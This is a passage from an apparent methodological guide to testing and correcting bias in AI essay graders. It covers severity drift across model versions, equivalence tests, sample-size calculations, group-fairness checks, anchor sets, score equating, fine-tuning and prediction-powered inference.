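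QWK clearly moved in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that such shifts would change severity and leave QWK the same. The signed biases suggest why, since QWK rose when the new version was closer to the human marks and fell when it was further away. The Llama models, whose QWK did not clearly move, fit the same pattern because they went from 30 points too generous to 40 too harsh, which is about as far from the human marks. Someone monitoring only QWK would have missed this drop of about 70 points, but re-scoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule would reveal it.

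All the models ran on one hosting platform, so some of the shifts could come from the platform's software rather than the models. The audit covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but not the later Claude 5 or GPT-6 models.

### Rewording the rubric

Rewording a rubric can change how graders rank by severity, even when the model and essays stay the same. In Sunkavalli's check on reworded rubrics, the severity ranking of the 11 graders was more stable in Portuguese than in English. About 3 of the 55 pairs of graders swapped places in Portuguese (a rank agreement of 0.89), compared with about 12 in English (0.56).

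The English result is less alarming than it looks, because small shifts were enough to reorder the graders. On the essay task for which Sunkavalli reports how the paraphrase affected spread, nine of the 11 graders were within 7% of the scale of each other under the original rubric. The gap between the harshest and most generous grader changed less, from 33% of the scale to 26%. Still, a teacher who picks the least harsh of several similar graders can't count on it remaining the least harsh after an edit to the rubric.

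### Whether stronger models need less prompting

If stronger models applied the right standard without detailed instructions, less prompting would need to carry over from one model to another. Among open-weight models, Habibullah and colleagues found only a weak and non-significant relationship between a model's size and how much the strict persona multiplied its error (a rank correlation of −0.21). Among closed models, the more capable one from each company held up better under the strict persona. The table shows MAE with the neutral prompt and then with the strict one.

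| Grader | Computer vision exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 → 5.75 | 7.53 → 9.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 → 2.75 | 3.40 → 3.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 → 6.90 | 4.30 → 5.11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 → 4.43 | 3.54 → 3.70 |

The difference between the two GPT models is small on the first exam. On the second, the size of GPT-5.5's error stays steady, but its grading shifts from slightly generous to slightly harsh.

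Resisting a bad instruction is not the same as having no use for a good one. Averaging Yin and colleagues' results over their seven biases gives these scores:

| Grader | Plain prompt | Bias warning | Self-critique | Share of errors self-critique removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.912 | 0.935 | 0.943 | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.869 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 26% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.806 | 0.858 | 0.879 | 38% |

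Gemma gained the most points from self-critique, but it also had the most errors to fix. Relative to the number of errors each model started with, Claude gained almost as much.

For questions with a definite answer, the reference material can matter more than the model. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small models given a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones, and that the choice of grader accounted for 0.2% of the variance in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer. But when Yeadon and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, false solutions to physics questions, the models followed them and their marks became less accurate, although they still ranked the answers about as well.

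The newest models still apply different grading standards. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded the same projects. When GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 graded repeatedly, each model's scores for the same project differed by only about 2 percentage points on average. But Claude Haiku 4.5's projects received an average of 0% from GPT-6 Sol, 2% from Opus 5.5 and 54% from Haiku itself. These figures include no human marks, so they can't show whether Haiku graded its own work too generously or the other two graded it too harshly.

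## How to test for the bias that remains

Suppose a university department's grader marks essays out of 100 and has been too harsh. The staff add some marked examples to the prompt and the sentence "Do not mark more harshly than these examples." The average mark now looks right on the essays they used while editing the prompt. They still need to know the residual bias, which is the systematic error on essays they didn't use to choose the prompt.

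### The steps

1. Before looking at any results, write down the suspected bias, its direction and the largest size the department would accept.
2. Divide the human-marked essays at random. Choose the prompt on one part and test it on the other, because a prompt's results on the essays used to choose it are partly luck.
3. Grade the test essays with the old prompt, the new prompt, and the new prompt without the added sentence. Keep the model version and settings the same, and start a fresh session for each essay.
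4. Calculate the signed bias separately for each model, cohort, criterion and score level.
5. Check whether the whole range of plausible values for the bias lies within the accepted limit.
6. Save every score, and test again when the model, the prompt, the essay task or the students change.

The limit in step 1 should depend on what the marks are used to decide. If marks average 60 with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 and the pass mark is 50, about 16% of students fail. A grader that takes two marks off everyone raises that to 21%. A department that finds that increase unacceptable needs a limit below two marks.

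The third run in step 3 shows what the added sentence contributed. Here are some invented results:

| Prompt | Signed bias |
|---|---:|
| Old prompt | −5.0 |
| New prompt without the added sentence | −1.5 |
| New prompt | −1.0 |

The marked examples produced most of the improvement here, and the sentence added only half a mark. Without the middle row, the staff might credit the sentence with the whole improvement and recommend it to colleagues who have no marked examples.

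### How many essays to use

The number of essays depends on how much the grader's errors vary. Suppose they have an SD of 8 marks, and the department wants an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 2 marks with the usual 5% significance test. The number needed is

$$
n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{\text{SD}^2}{\text{bias}^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{8^2}{2^2} \approx 126
$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the bias quadruples the number of essays.

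| Question | Essays needed |
|---|---:|
| Is there a bias of 2 marks? | 126 |
| Is there a bias of 1 mark? | 503 |
| Does the bias differ by 2 marks between two groups? | 251 in each group |
| Did a new prompt move the average by 2 marks on the same essays? | 50 |

The last row assumes that the change in score from one prompt to the other has an SD of 5 marks. This SD is lower because each essay is compared with itself, so differences in how hard the essays are to mark largely cancel. The human marks cancel completely, so the staff can measure how far a prompt moved the scores without them. They need human marks only to find out whether the scores moved in the right direction.

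Part of the 8-mark SD is noise in the human marks. If that noise has an SD of 6, averaging two people's marks for each essay reduces the number of essays needed from 126 to 91, but raises the number of human marks from 126 to 182. Marking more essays once each is therefore more efficient for measuring signed bias alone, although some of the tests below need a sample of essays marked by two people.

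### Why "not significant" does not mean "unbiased"

If a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 8 marks, a test on 20 essays will find a significant bias only when the average error exceeds about 3.7 marks. The test would therefore usually miss the bias of a grader that is two marks too harsh.

An equivalence test avoids this by making the department show that the bias is small. With a limit of ±2 marks, the grader passes only if the 90% confidence interval for the bias lies between −2 and +2. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit. With 126 essays, the interval extends 1.17 marks either side of the observed bias, so the grader passes if the observed bias is no larger than about 0.8 marks in either direction.

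| Essays | Observed bias | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within ±2? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 126 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No | Yes |
| 126 | 1.1 | −0.1 to 2.3 | No | Not shown |
| 126 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 | Yes | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the test has neither found a bias nor ruled out an unacceptable one, so the department needs more essays. In the last row, there is a bias, but it is too small to matter by the department's standard.

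Sunkavalli used this kind of test to check whether new model versions agreed with human markers as well as old ones, with a limit of ±0.02 on the change in QWK. From Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick, the 90% interval for the change ran from −0.013 to +0.030. Because the interval contains zero but extends past 0.02, the test established neither that agreement changed nor that it stayed within the limit.

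With 126 essays, even an unbiased grader would pass the department's test only about 75% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 137 essays. If the grader's true bias is one mark, which is within the limit, reaching 80% takes about 396 essays.

### Testing many things at once

With three models, four cohorts and five criteria, step 4 produces 60 comparisons. At the 5% level, about three would look significant even if no bias existed. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

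The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 60 comparisons, detecting a 2-mark bias then takes about 280 essays per comparison instead of 126. It is often better to choose a few comparisons in advance and treat results from the rest as tentative until they are checked on new essays.

Another remedy is to work out how large the biggest difference would be by chance. Sunkavalli ranked 12 graders by QWK, corrected each one's severity and ranked them again. This reversed the order of 16 of the 66 possible pairs, but none of the reversals was larger than chance could plausibly produce. To test this, he shuffled the corrections among the graders many times and recorded the largest reversal each time. In 95% of the shuffles it was 0.107 or less, and the largest real reversal was only 0.029. The test could have missed reversals smaller than about 0.11, so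 small effects of severity on the rankings remain possible.

Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. Requiring every cohort to pass makes it harder for an unbiased grader to pass, though it doesn't make it easier to clear a biased one by mistake. With four cohorts of 126 essays each, an unbiased grader has about a one in three chance of passing in all four. About 204 essays per cohort would raise that chance to 80%.

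### A method that stops too soon

Kucia and colleagues propose a way to find the smallest number of essays that reveals a bias. They start with five essays and calculate a 95% interval for the average error by bootstrapping, which means drawing 10,000 new samples from the same essays with replacement and measuring how much the average varies. If the interval includes zero, they add five more essays and repeat until it doesn't.

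For the essays with six scores, five essays were enough to detect the bias in at least 90% of the 120 combinations of model, prompt, criterion and part of the collection. For the essays with one overall score, the median number needed was 10, but one combination needed 1,460. The results for grammar are believable because a grader that marks a full point too low on a five-point scale will look harsh on almost any five essays.

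As a general test, however, the method finds bias too often. If all five errors have the same sign, every bootstrap average has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. With an unbiased grader whose errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, this happens in one sample out of 16 on average. The interval also excludes zero for some samples with four errors of the same sign, which brings the false alarm rate to roughly 15% for normally distributed errors.

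Each added batch is then another opportunity for a false alarm. Even if every interval had exactly a 5% false alarm rate, checking 20 times on the way to 100 essays would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

Stopping early also exaggerates the size of the bias. With an SD of 8 marks, the interval from five essays typically excludes zero only if the observed bias is more than about 6 marks. If the true bias is 2, a test that stops after five essays with such an interval will overstate it threefold. The method is therefore useful for showing that a large bias can be noticed quickly, but a department should fix its sample size in advance.

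### Changing one feature at a time

Rewritten pairs are well suited to testing for biases about style, formatting or length, because they need no human marks. The staff take real essays of varied quality and change one feature, for example by replacing formal phrases with informal ones. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test checks that the argument is unchanged. The grader marks each version in a separate call, and the average difference in marks between the versions is the effect of the feature.

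If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 4 marks, 32 pairs are enough to detect a 2-mark effect with 80% power. The staff should also run the pairs without the bias warning. If informal essays lose 3 marks without the warning and 1 mark with it, the warning has removed two thirds of the penalty. Jadhav and colleagues' study of informal essays did not include this comparison.

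Rewriting an essay can change its score even if the style stays the same. A second set of pairs, each matching an essay with a reworded version in the same style, can measure this effect. If the reworded versions also lose a mark, only the informal versions' loss beyond that mark is due to informality.

Rewritten pairs can only test features that someone thinks to change. They may also miss biases that appear when several features occur together, as they do in real second-language students' writing.

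### Comparing groups of students

Real essays avoid that problem, but the groups may differ in quality. Two simple ways to adjust for this difference can err in opposite directions.

One test is to compare essays that received the same human mark, as Gayed did for writers with different first languages. Suppose one group deserves an average of 70 and another 60, and 64% of the variance in each group's human marks reflects quality. Among essays that humans gave 65, those from the stronger group deserve 66.8 on average and those from the weaker group 63.2, because of regression to the mean. A perfect grader would therefore appear to favour the stronger group by 3.6 marks.

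The other is to calculate each group's signed bias and subtract one from the other. A perfect grader then shows no difference. But suppose a grader moves every mark a fifth of the way towards 65, whoever wrote the essay. It takes one mark from the average essay in the stronger group and adds one to the average essay in the weaker group, so it appears biased against the stronger group by two marks.

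If two people mark each essay, the staff can match the groups on one person's mark and measure the grader's error against the other's. A perfect grader then shows no difference between the groups, and the compressing grader's apparent bias falls from 2 marks to about 0.7.

Bias is also hard to measure in small groups. Gayed's 12,100 essays included only 15 by German speakers in the low band. With 15 essays and an SD of 8 marks, the 95% interval for a group's bias would extend more than four marks either side of the estimate.

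### The limits that testing organisations use

Testing organisations usually report the gap between machine and human scores as a standardised mean difference (SMD), so that one limit can apply to different scales:

$$
\text{SMD} = \frac{\text{average grader score} - \text{average human score}}{\text{standard deviation of the human scores}}
$$

Some organisations divide by a pooled standard deviation of the two sets of scores, or subtract in the other order. The most common limit is 0.15 in either direction, which is 1.5 marks if human marks have a standard deviation of 10. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, trace it to a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. As *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025) summarises it, the framework calls for four checks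 by group:

- the SMD between human and machine scores;
- how strongly the two sets of scores are associated;
- the reliability of the machine's scores;
- how well they predict a second human mark or some outside measure.

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) notes that organisations typically report only the SMD. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* gives 0.10 as an example of a stricter limit and says each student group must be checked separately.

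The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* shows these limits in use. An automated scoring engine trained on human marks scored about 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions, and humans gave the final score for 28% of them. The SMD had to be within 0.15. Where two human markers could be compared, the engine's QWK also had to be no more than 0.10 below theirs, and its rate of exact agreement no more than 5.25 percentage points below. Every essay task met the limits that applied to it for all seven student groups. One of the eight two-point short-answer questions missed the exact-agreement limit for boys, and one missed it for students still learning English.

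The agency could check these limits with precision because humans had marked a random sample of at least 29,000 answers to each question. The department has only 126 essays. If their human marks had an SD of 10, the 95% interval for the SMD would extend 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so the department could barely distinguish an unbiased grader from one at the limit.

A result just inside the limit still requires judgement. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, by McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2022), describes a test on which two short-answer questions had relatively large SMDs for a racial or ethnic group, 0.12 and 0.145. ETS, which runs TOEFL, accepted the first because the group was small and a review found no fairness problem. It dropped the second from reported scores, even though 0.145 is below the usual limit, because the group was large, the effect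 on its scores was substantial, and a review found the question's wording potentially troublesome.

Individual students' scores can also be far off when the SMD is small, because high and low errors cancel. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with an SMD of 0.01 and a QWK of 0.86 on which the automated score was still a poor predictor of the "true" human score, meaning the average that many markers would give. The automated score's squared error was only 25% lower than the error from giving every answer the average score.

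That measure of prediction can't replace the SMD either. A bias lowers it by the square of the SMD, so a bias with an SMD of 0.15 lowers it by only about 0.02.

### When one criterion treats groups differently

A grader may be fair overall but penalise one group on a particular criterion. Testing specialists use the term differential functioning when students of equal ability from different groups have different chances of success. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual test, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which matches students on their total score and then compares the groups' success rates. In this invented example, the grader decides whether each essay meets a standard for grammar.

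| Total score | Native speakers: met, not met | Second-language writers: met, not met |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 40, 60 | 30, 70 |
| Middle | 60, 40 | 50, 50 |

For each level, the procedure multiplies native speakers' successes by second-language writers' failures and divides by the number of students, which gives 14 and 15. It does the same for native speakers' failures and second-language writers' successes, which gives 9 and 10. Then it divides one total by the other:

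$$
\hat{\alpha} = \frac{14 + 15}{9 + 10} \approx 1.53
$$

A value of 1 would mean no difference. Here, native speakers' odds of meeting the standard are about one and a half times those of second-language writers with similar totals. Testing organisations often multiply the natural logarithm of this ratio by −2.35 and report the result, which in this case is about −1.0.

Matching writers on the grader's own totals hides the bias if the grader marks second-language writers too low on every criterion, because their totals are then too low as well. Matching on human totals avoids this but brings in the human markers' errors. Even a clear result doesn't prove unfairness, because second-language writers may make more grammar mistakes than native speakers with the same total.

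### The many-facet Rasch model

When several graders score several criteria, a statistical model can estimate everything together. The many-facet Rasch model, which Sunkavalli used to measure severity and halo, predicts the odds that an essay receives a score of *k* instead of the score just below it:

$$
\log \frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - \alpha_j - \delta_d - \rho_r - \tau_k
$$

Here θ is the quality of essay *n*, α is the severity of grader *j*, δ is the difficulty of criterion *d*, ρ is the effect of repetition *r*, and τ is the difficulty of moving up to score *k*. If a grader's severity rises by 1, the odds of the higher score fall by a factor of about 2.7, so a 50% chance becomes 27%.

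An analyst can test for group bias by adding a term for each combination of grader and group. The term shows whether a grader is harsher to one group than its overall severity would predict. Sunkavalli couldn't do this because the essays he studied didn't include information about the writers' backgrounds.

The model is most useful when different graders mark different essays, because it can distinguish a harsh grader from a weak set of essays as long as some essays or graders link the sets. If every grader marks every essay, plain averages may be enough. In Sunkavalli's study, plain averages ranked the graders' severity in the same order as the model did.

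The model also assumes that scores for separate criteria are independent once essay quality and the other terms are accounted for. Graders can violate this assumption through halo, which makes the scores move together. A standard measure of fit should be near 1, but in Sunkavalli's data it ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. He therefore treated the model as a description and checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages. Even a good fit wouldn't show which grader is right, because the model measures severity relative to whatever the analyst sets as zero.

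### Comparing a grader with a third human

When a test uses human marks, random errors in those marks make the result less certain, and errors that the markers share can make a fair grader look biased or hide a real bias. One common response is to check whether the grader disagrees with human markers more than they disagree with each other.

Habibullah and colleagues use this benchmark on their computer vision exam, comparing the grader's MAE with the average difference between two humans, 2.61 marks. The comparison favors the grader, because its MAE is measured against the average of two humans' marks, which is less noisy than either mark alone.

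If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, this advantage would give a grader as noisy as one human an MAE about 13% below the difference between two humans, or 2.26 marks on this exam. A grader 22% noisier than a human would still match the benchmark.

The paired third-grader test compares like with like. For each student, it takes the grader's average distance from each human separately and subtracts the distance between the humans:

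$$
d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|A - G_1| + |A - G_2|\right) - |G_1 - G_2|
$$

A is the grader's mark, and G₁ and G₂ are the humans' marks. If the humans give 24 and 28 and the grader gives 27, *d* is 2 − 4 = −2. If the grader gives 20 instead, *d* is 6 − 4 = +2. Over many students, *d* would average zero for a third human who marked like the other two.

| Grader | MAE | Average *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
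| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.64 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.36) |
| Gemini Flash-Lite, reasoning mode on | 2.05 | −0.19 (−0.39 to +0.01) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | +0.19 (−0.02 to +0.41) |

All three graders beat the 2.61 benchmark, but only Gemini 3 Flash clearly disagreed with the humans less than the humans disagreed with each other. Habibullah and colleagues describe the other two as at parity with a human. For GPT-5.5, that is reasonable only if an extra 0.41 marks of disagreement would be too small to matter. The same issue arises with any result that isn't statistically significant.

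The test can also pass a biased grader. Suppose a grader has no random error but takes 2.2 marks off every script. On this exam, it would disagree with each human about as much as the humans disagree with each other, so *d* would average about zero. Its consistency would offset its harshness in *d*, but a student just above the pass mark could still fail because of the lost marks. Signed bias therefore needs its own test, even for a grader that does better than a third human.

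### Noticing when the grader changes

A grader that passes this year may fail next year if the provider changes the model. To check, the staff can keep a fixed set of essays, called an anchor set, and run the grader on it again whenever the model might have changed. These essays should not appear in the prompt as examples.

Sunkavalli tested how many anchor essays this takes, using the five changes of model version in his study. He averaged the scores from three calls per essay for each version, then tested whether the average difference between versions was zero. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points on the 1,000-point scale, required about 100 essays.

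Twenty essays are enough to detect large changes because the test compares each essay with itself. The score differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so a test with 20 essays can usually detect a shift of roughly 30 to 65 points. A department that wants to detect smaller shifts needs more essays.

Monitoring QWK is less efficient than monitoring the average score, and it doesn't show the direction of a change. For the largest change, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, a QWK monitor detected it 77% of the time with 20 essays and 93% with 50.

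The comparison needs scores from the old version, which may itself be unavailable by the time the staff want those scores. During Sunkavalli's study, a provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4. He discovered this through a separate check, in which he sent 12 fixed essays to every model at the start, middle and end of data collection. Unannounced changes are harder to spot, so the anchor set is worth grading on a schedule as well as after announced updates.

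ETS describes a similar check for human markers that also compares marks at each score level. Once a year, one testing programme mixed 2,000 old answers in with new ones, including at least 25 at every score from 1 to 5. It flagged a question if the average mark for the old answers at any level had changed by more than 0.25 points. This can catch a marker who has become harsher on strong work and more generous to weak work, even if the overall average hasn't changed. But answers that first received a 5 tend to score slightly lower the second time because of regression to the mean, so a flag at the top or bottom of the scale doesn't prove that the markers changed.

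An anchor set can't reveal problems caused by new students or a new essay task, because its essays never change. The Texas agency checks for these problems by sending a random sample of about 10% of each year's answers to human markers and comparing their scores with the engine's every day during the test period. A department could do the same on a smaller scale by having staff mark a random sample of each new cohort's essays without seeing the grader's scores.

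## Correcting scores outside the prompt

A department that has measured its grader's residual bias can correct the marks after grading, retrain the grader or have people re-mark some of the work. All three need human marks, as does testing a new prompt.

| Remedy | Human marks needed | Other cost | Errors it can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | None to write it, often 100 or more to test it | Very little | Depends on the wording, which may add new errors |
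| Add a constant to every mark | 10 to 100 | Very little | Severity |
| Stretch the marks as well | About 100 | Very little | Severity, some compression |
| Retrain the grader | Hundreds to thousands | Computing time, technical skill | Severity, compression, sensitivity to wording |
| Re-mark some work by hand | One or two per essay | Staff time | Any error the marker notices |

Adding a constant can't undo a preference for citations, because it changes every mark equally. A prompt can target that preference, but sometimes it also makes the model much worse at picking the better answer. When two answers differed moderately in quality, the strictest prompt in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* made Claude pick the better, plainly presented one 89 percentage points less often.

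### Three ways to convert marks

Testing organisations use equating to make marks from different versions of a test comparable. The same methods can convert a grader's marks to the human scale, using an anchor set that both the grader and humans have marked.

A constant offset adds the difference between the two averages to every mark. Linear equating also matches the spread:

$$
\text{corrected mark} = \text{human average} + \frac{\text{human SD}}{\text{grader SD}} \times (\text{grader mark} - \text{grader average})
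$$

Equipercentile equating matches ranks. The grader's lowest mark becomes the lowest human mark, its middle mark becomes the middle human mark, and so on.

In this invented anchor set, the grader averages 55 and the human 65, and the human marks are twice as spread out.

| Essay | Human | Grader | Offset | Linear | Equipercentile |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 61 | 51 | 61 | 57 | 57 |
| B | 57 | 52 | 62 | 59 | 61 |
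| C | 63 | 55 | 65 | 65 | 63 |
| D | 75 | 58 | 68 | 71 | 69 |
| E | 69 | 59 | 69 | 73 | 75 |
| RMSE | | 10.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

All three methods remove most of the error, but none can change the grader's ranking. The human ranked A above B and D above E, and the grader ranked both pairs in the opposite order. Equipercentile equating therefore reproduces the set of five human marks exactly but gives four of them to the wrong essays.

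The methods also differ on marks outside the range of the anchor set. If the grader gives a new essay 65, the offset raises the mark to 75 and linear equating raises it to 85. Equipercentile equating has no anchor essay with a mark that high to use.

### How much error remains

Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Brazilian practice essays after finishing the pre-registered analyses. In each of 200 random splits, he estimated the corrections from anchor essays and tested them on 400 others. The table shows the average RMSE of the graders on the 1,000-point scale.

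| Correction | Anchor essays | RMSE |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear equating | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 100 | 178 |

With ten anchor essays, the offset achieved about three quarters of the improvement it achieved with 100. The difference between the offset and linear equating was too small to be sure it was real.

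The remaining errors are large. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human mark would produce an RMSE of about 180. Without correction, the graders did worse than that on average. Their correlation with the human marks averaged about 0.52, and the best possible straight-line conversion then has an RMSE of about

$$
180 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.52^2} \approx 154
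$$

More anchor essays would therefore hardly improve on the 154 that Sunkavalli reports.

He attributes the poor result of equipercentile equating to overfitting, meaning that it copied quirks of the 100 anchor essays. A larger anchor set might not help much, though. Any conversion that gives the grader's marks the same average and spread as the human marks has an RMSE of about

$$
180 \times \sqrt{2 \times (1 - 0.52)} \approx 176
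$$

That would also apply to linear equating as defined above, so Sunkavalli's 154 probably comes from a regression line, the straight line with the smallest squared error. A regression line stretches marks less when the grader's ranking of the essays differs more from the humans' ranking. This keeps errors small but leaves the marks bunched. Matching the full human spread makes high and low marks as common as they are in human grading, but it also magnifies the grader's mistakes.

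### Wrong results at the pass mark

Sunkavalli also tested the corrections on Nova Lite's marks at the 600-point pass mark. Judged by the human marks, the uncorrected grader wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. With an offset based on 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Linear equating gave the same result, and equipercentile equating gave 14% for each type of error.

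The offset therefore more than halved the share of wrong results, from 57% to 26%. But in a cohort of 200, 20 students would still fail wrongly and 32 would pass wrongly. A different offset would mostly reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other, because Nova Lite and the humans rank the essays differently.

Sunkavalli concludes that none of the twelve graders is fit to make pass or fail decisions unassisted. Nova Lite had the lowest correlation with the human marks, so other graders might do better. Some of the 26% may also be mistakes in the human marks. Even so, a department would need much stronger evidence before letting a grader fail students on its own.

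### One correction for each use

A correction is valid only for the conditions in which staff measured it. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating offsets from small human-marked sets before considering large-scale retraining, though they didn't test the corrected scores. Their results suggest using a separate offset for each criterion. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B marked learners 0.50 points too low on language and 0.24 too low on organisation, but 0.18 too high on content. Adding the average shortfall of 0.19 to all three scores would roughly double the error on content.

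New model versions need their own offsets too. Sunkavalli calibrated Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 anchor essays, which removed the 133-point gap between them on average, but a single calibration could still be off by up to about 13 points.

### Retraining the grader

Fine-tuning on human-marked work changes the grader itself. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open-weight models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. They trained one adapter per model on about 3,900 marked answers from the computer vision and machine learning exams. The target for each answer was the average of two human marks.

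They tested the models on students whose work was not in the training data. The table shows MAE before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Computer vision exam | Machine learning exam |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 6.60 → 1.84 | 6.48 → 3.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 4.06 → 1.89 | 7.70 → 3.29 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.76 → 1.75 | 8.60 → 3.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.29 → 1.88 | 4.66 → 3.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.99 → 2.01 | 12.30 → 3.37 |
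| Difference between two humans | 2.83 | 5.19 |

On the paired third-grader test, the fine-tuned models did significantly better than a human in nine of the ten cases and as well as a human in the tenth.

An offset could not have done this for Llama. Before fine-tuning, its marks on the computer vision exam barely distinguished between students, with a standard deviation of 2.1 compared with 8.0 for the human marks. Fine-tuning raised Llama's standard deviation to more than 7.

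Fine-tuning also removed nearly all of the harsh personas' effect. Before it, the strict persona raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's MAE on the computer vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81. Afterward, no harsh persona raised any model's MAE by more than 0.32 marks on either exam. A lenient persona could still change Qwen3-Coder-30B's MAE by up to 1.81.

However, the test students answered the same exam questions as the students in the training data. A department that writes a new exam each year should expect results closer to those of adapters trained on one exam and tested on the other. In that test, average MAE fell from 5.54 to 3.57 on the computer vision exam and from 7.95 to 5.36 on the machine learning exam. Both figures are still above the difference between two human graders. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, likewise treat a fine-tuned grader's performance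 on new questions as one of the things that must be demonstrated.

Fine-tuning also doesn't guarantee fairness between groups. Gayed's fine-tuned grader still gave speakers of European languages higher scores than speakers of East Asian languages whom human raters had placed in the same band. Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy human marks, including any bias in them. A small gap between groups adds little to the average error, so training to reduce that error may leave the gap in place.

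Training data can target a bias directly. *FairJudge* (2026) adds contrasting examples that teach a grader to give the same verdict when the only changes are to features unrelated to meaning. But in JudgeBiasBench, the model retrained on misleading features seemed to start treating good formatting as a bad sign, so a grader trained this way also needs testing for the opposite bias.

### Correcting an average with a few human marks

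Sometimes only an average matters, such as a course's pass rate or an AI model's score on a benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a grader scores a large set of work and humans score a small part of it. The grader's average is biased, and there are too few human scores to give a precise average on their own.

Prediction-powered inference combines them:

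$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{estimated average} = {} & \text{grader's average on the large set} \\
& + \text{average of (human} - \text{grader) on the small set}
\end{aligned}
$$

If the grader averages 58 on 2,000 essays, and humans score a random 100 of them an average of four marks higher than the grader does, the estimated average human score for all 2,000 is 62. This applies the constant offset to the average instead of to each student's score. A tuned version gives the grader's scores less weight when they predict human scores poorly. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human scores alone.

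Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a different correction for pass rates. It needs the grader's sensitivity, the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it fails:

$$
\text{true pass rate} = \frac{\text{grader's pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}
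$$

If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a pass rate of 60%, the true pass rate is 0.3 / 0.6, or 50%.

This correction is useful when cohorts differ. If the true pass rate falls to 30% the next year, the grader would pass 48% of the answers. Subtracting last year's ten-point excess gives 38%, but the formula gives the correct 30%. The formula works as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they might not if the new cohort has more borderline answers.

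It can also be less precise than using the human verdicts alone. With 200 human verdicts, half of which are passes, and unlimited grader verdicts, the 95% interval in the first example would extend 8.9 percentage points either side of the estimate. It would extend 6.9 points using the human verdicts alone, and about 5.5 using tuned prediction-powered inference.

### How many human marks a grader can save

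Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human scores these methods can replace. Suppose a study would need *n* human scores without a grader. If the correlation between grader and human scores is *r*, then however much work the grader scores, the study still needs at least

$$
n \times (1 - r^2)
$$

human scores. With *r*² = 0.7, a study that would need 200 human scores needs at least 60, or 65 if the grader scores 2,000 items. With the correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 in Sunkavalli's audit, the same study would still need at least 137 to 156 human scores, a saving of less than a third.

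*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for right-or-wrong scores, no method of correcting a grader's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the grader is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. In the paper's experiments, larger reductions were rare and appeared only when leading models graded much weaker ones. Students may well be weaker than the grader, so the limit needn't apply to their work, but a low correlation between the grader's scores and human scores still restricts the reduction.

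Adding more model graders doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 models with human labels on three language-reasoning tasks. The panel's average matched the distribution of human labels about as well as labels from 2.3 to 3.8 people would. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 4.0 people.

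### Different corrections for different groups

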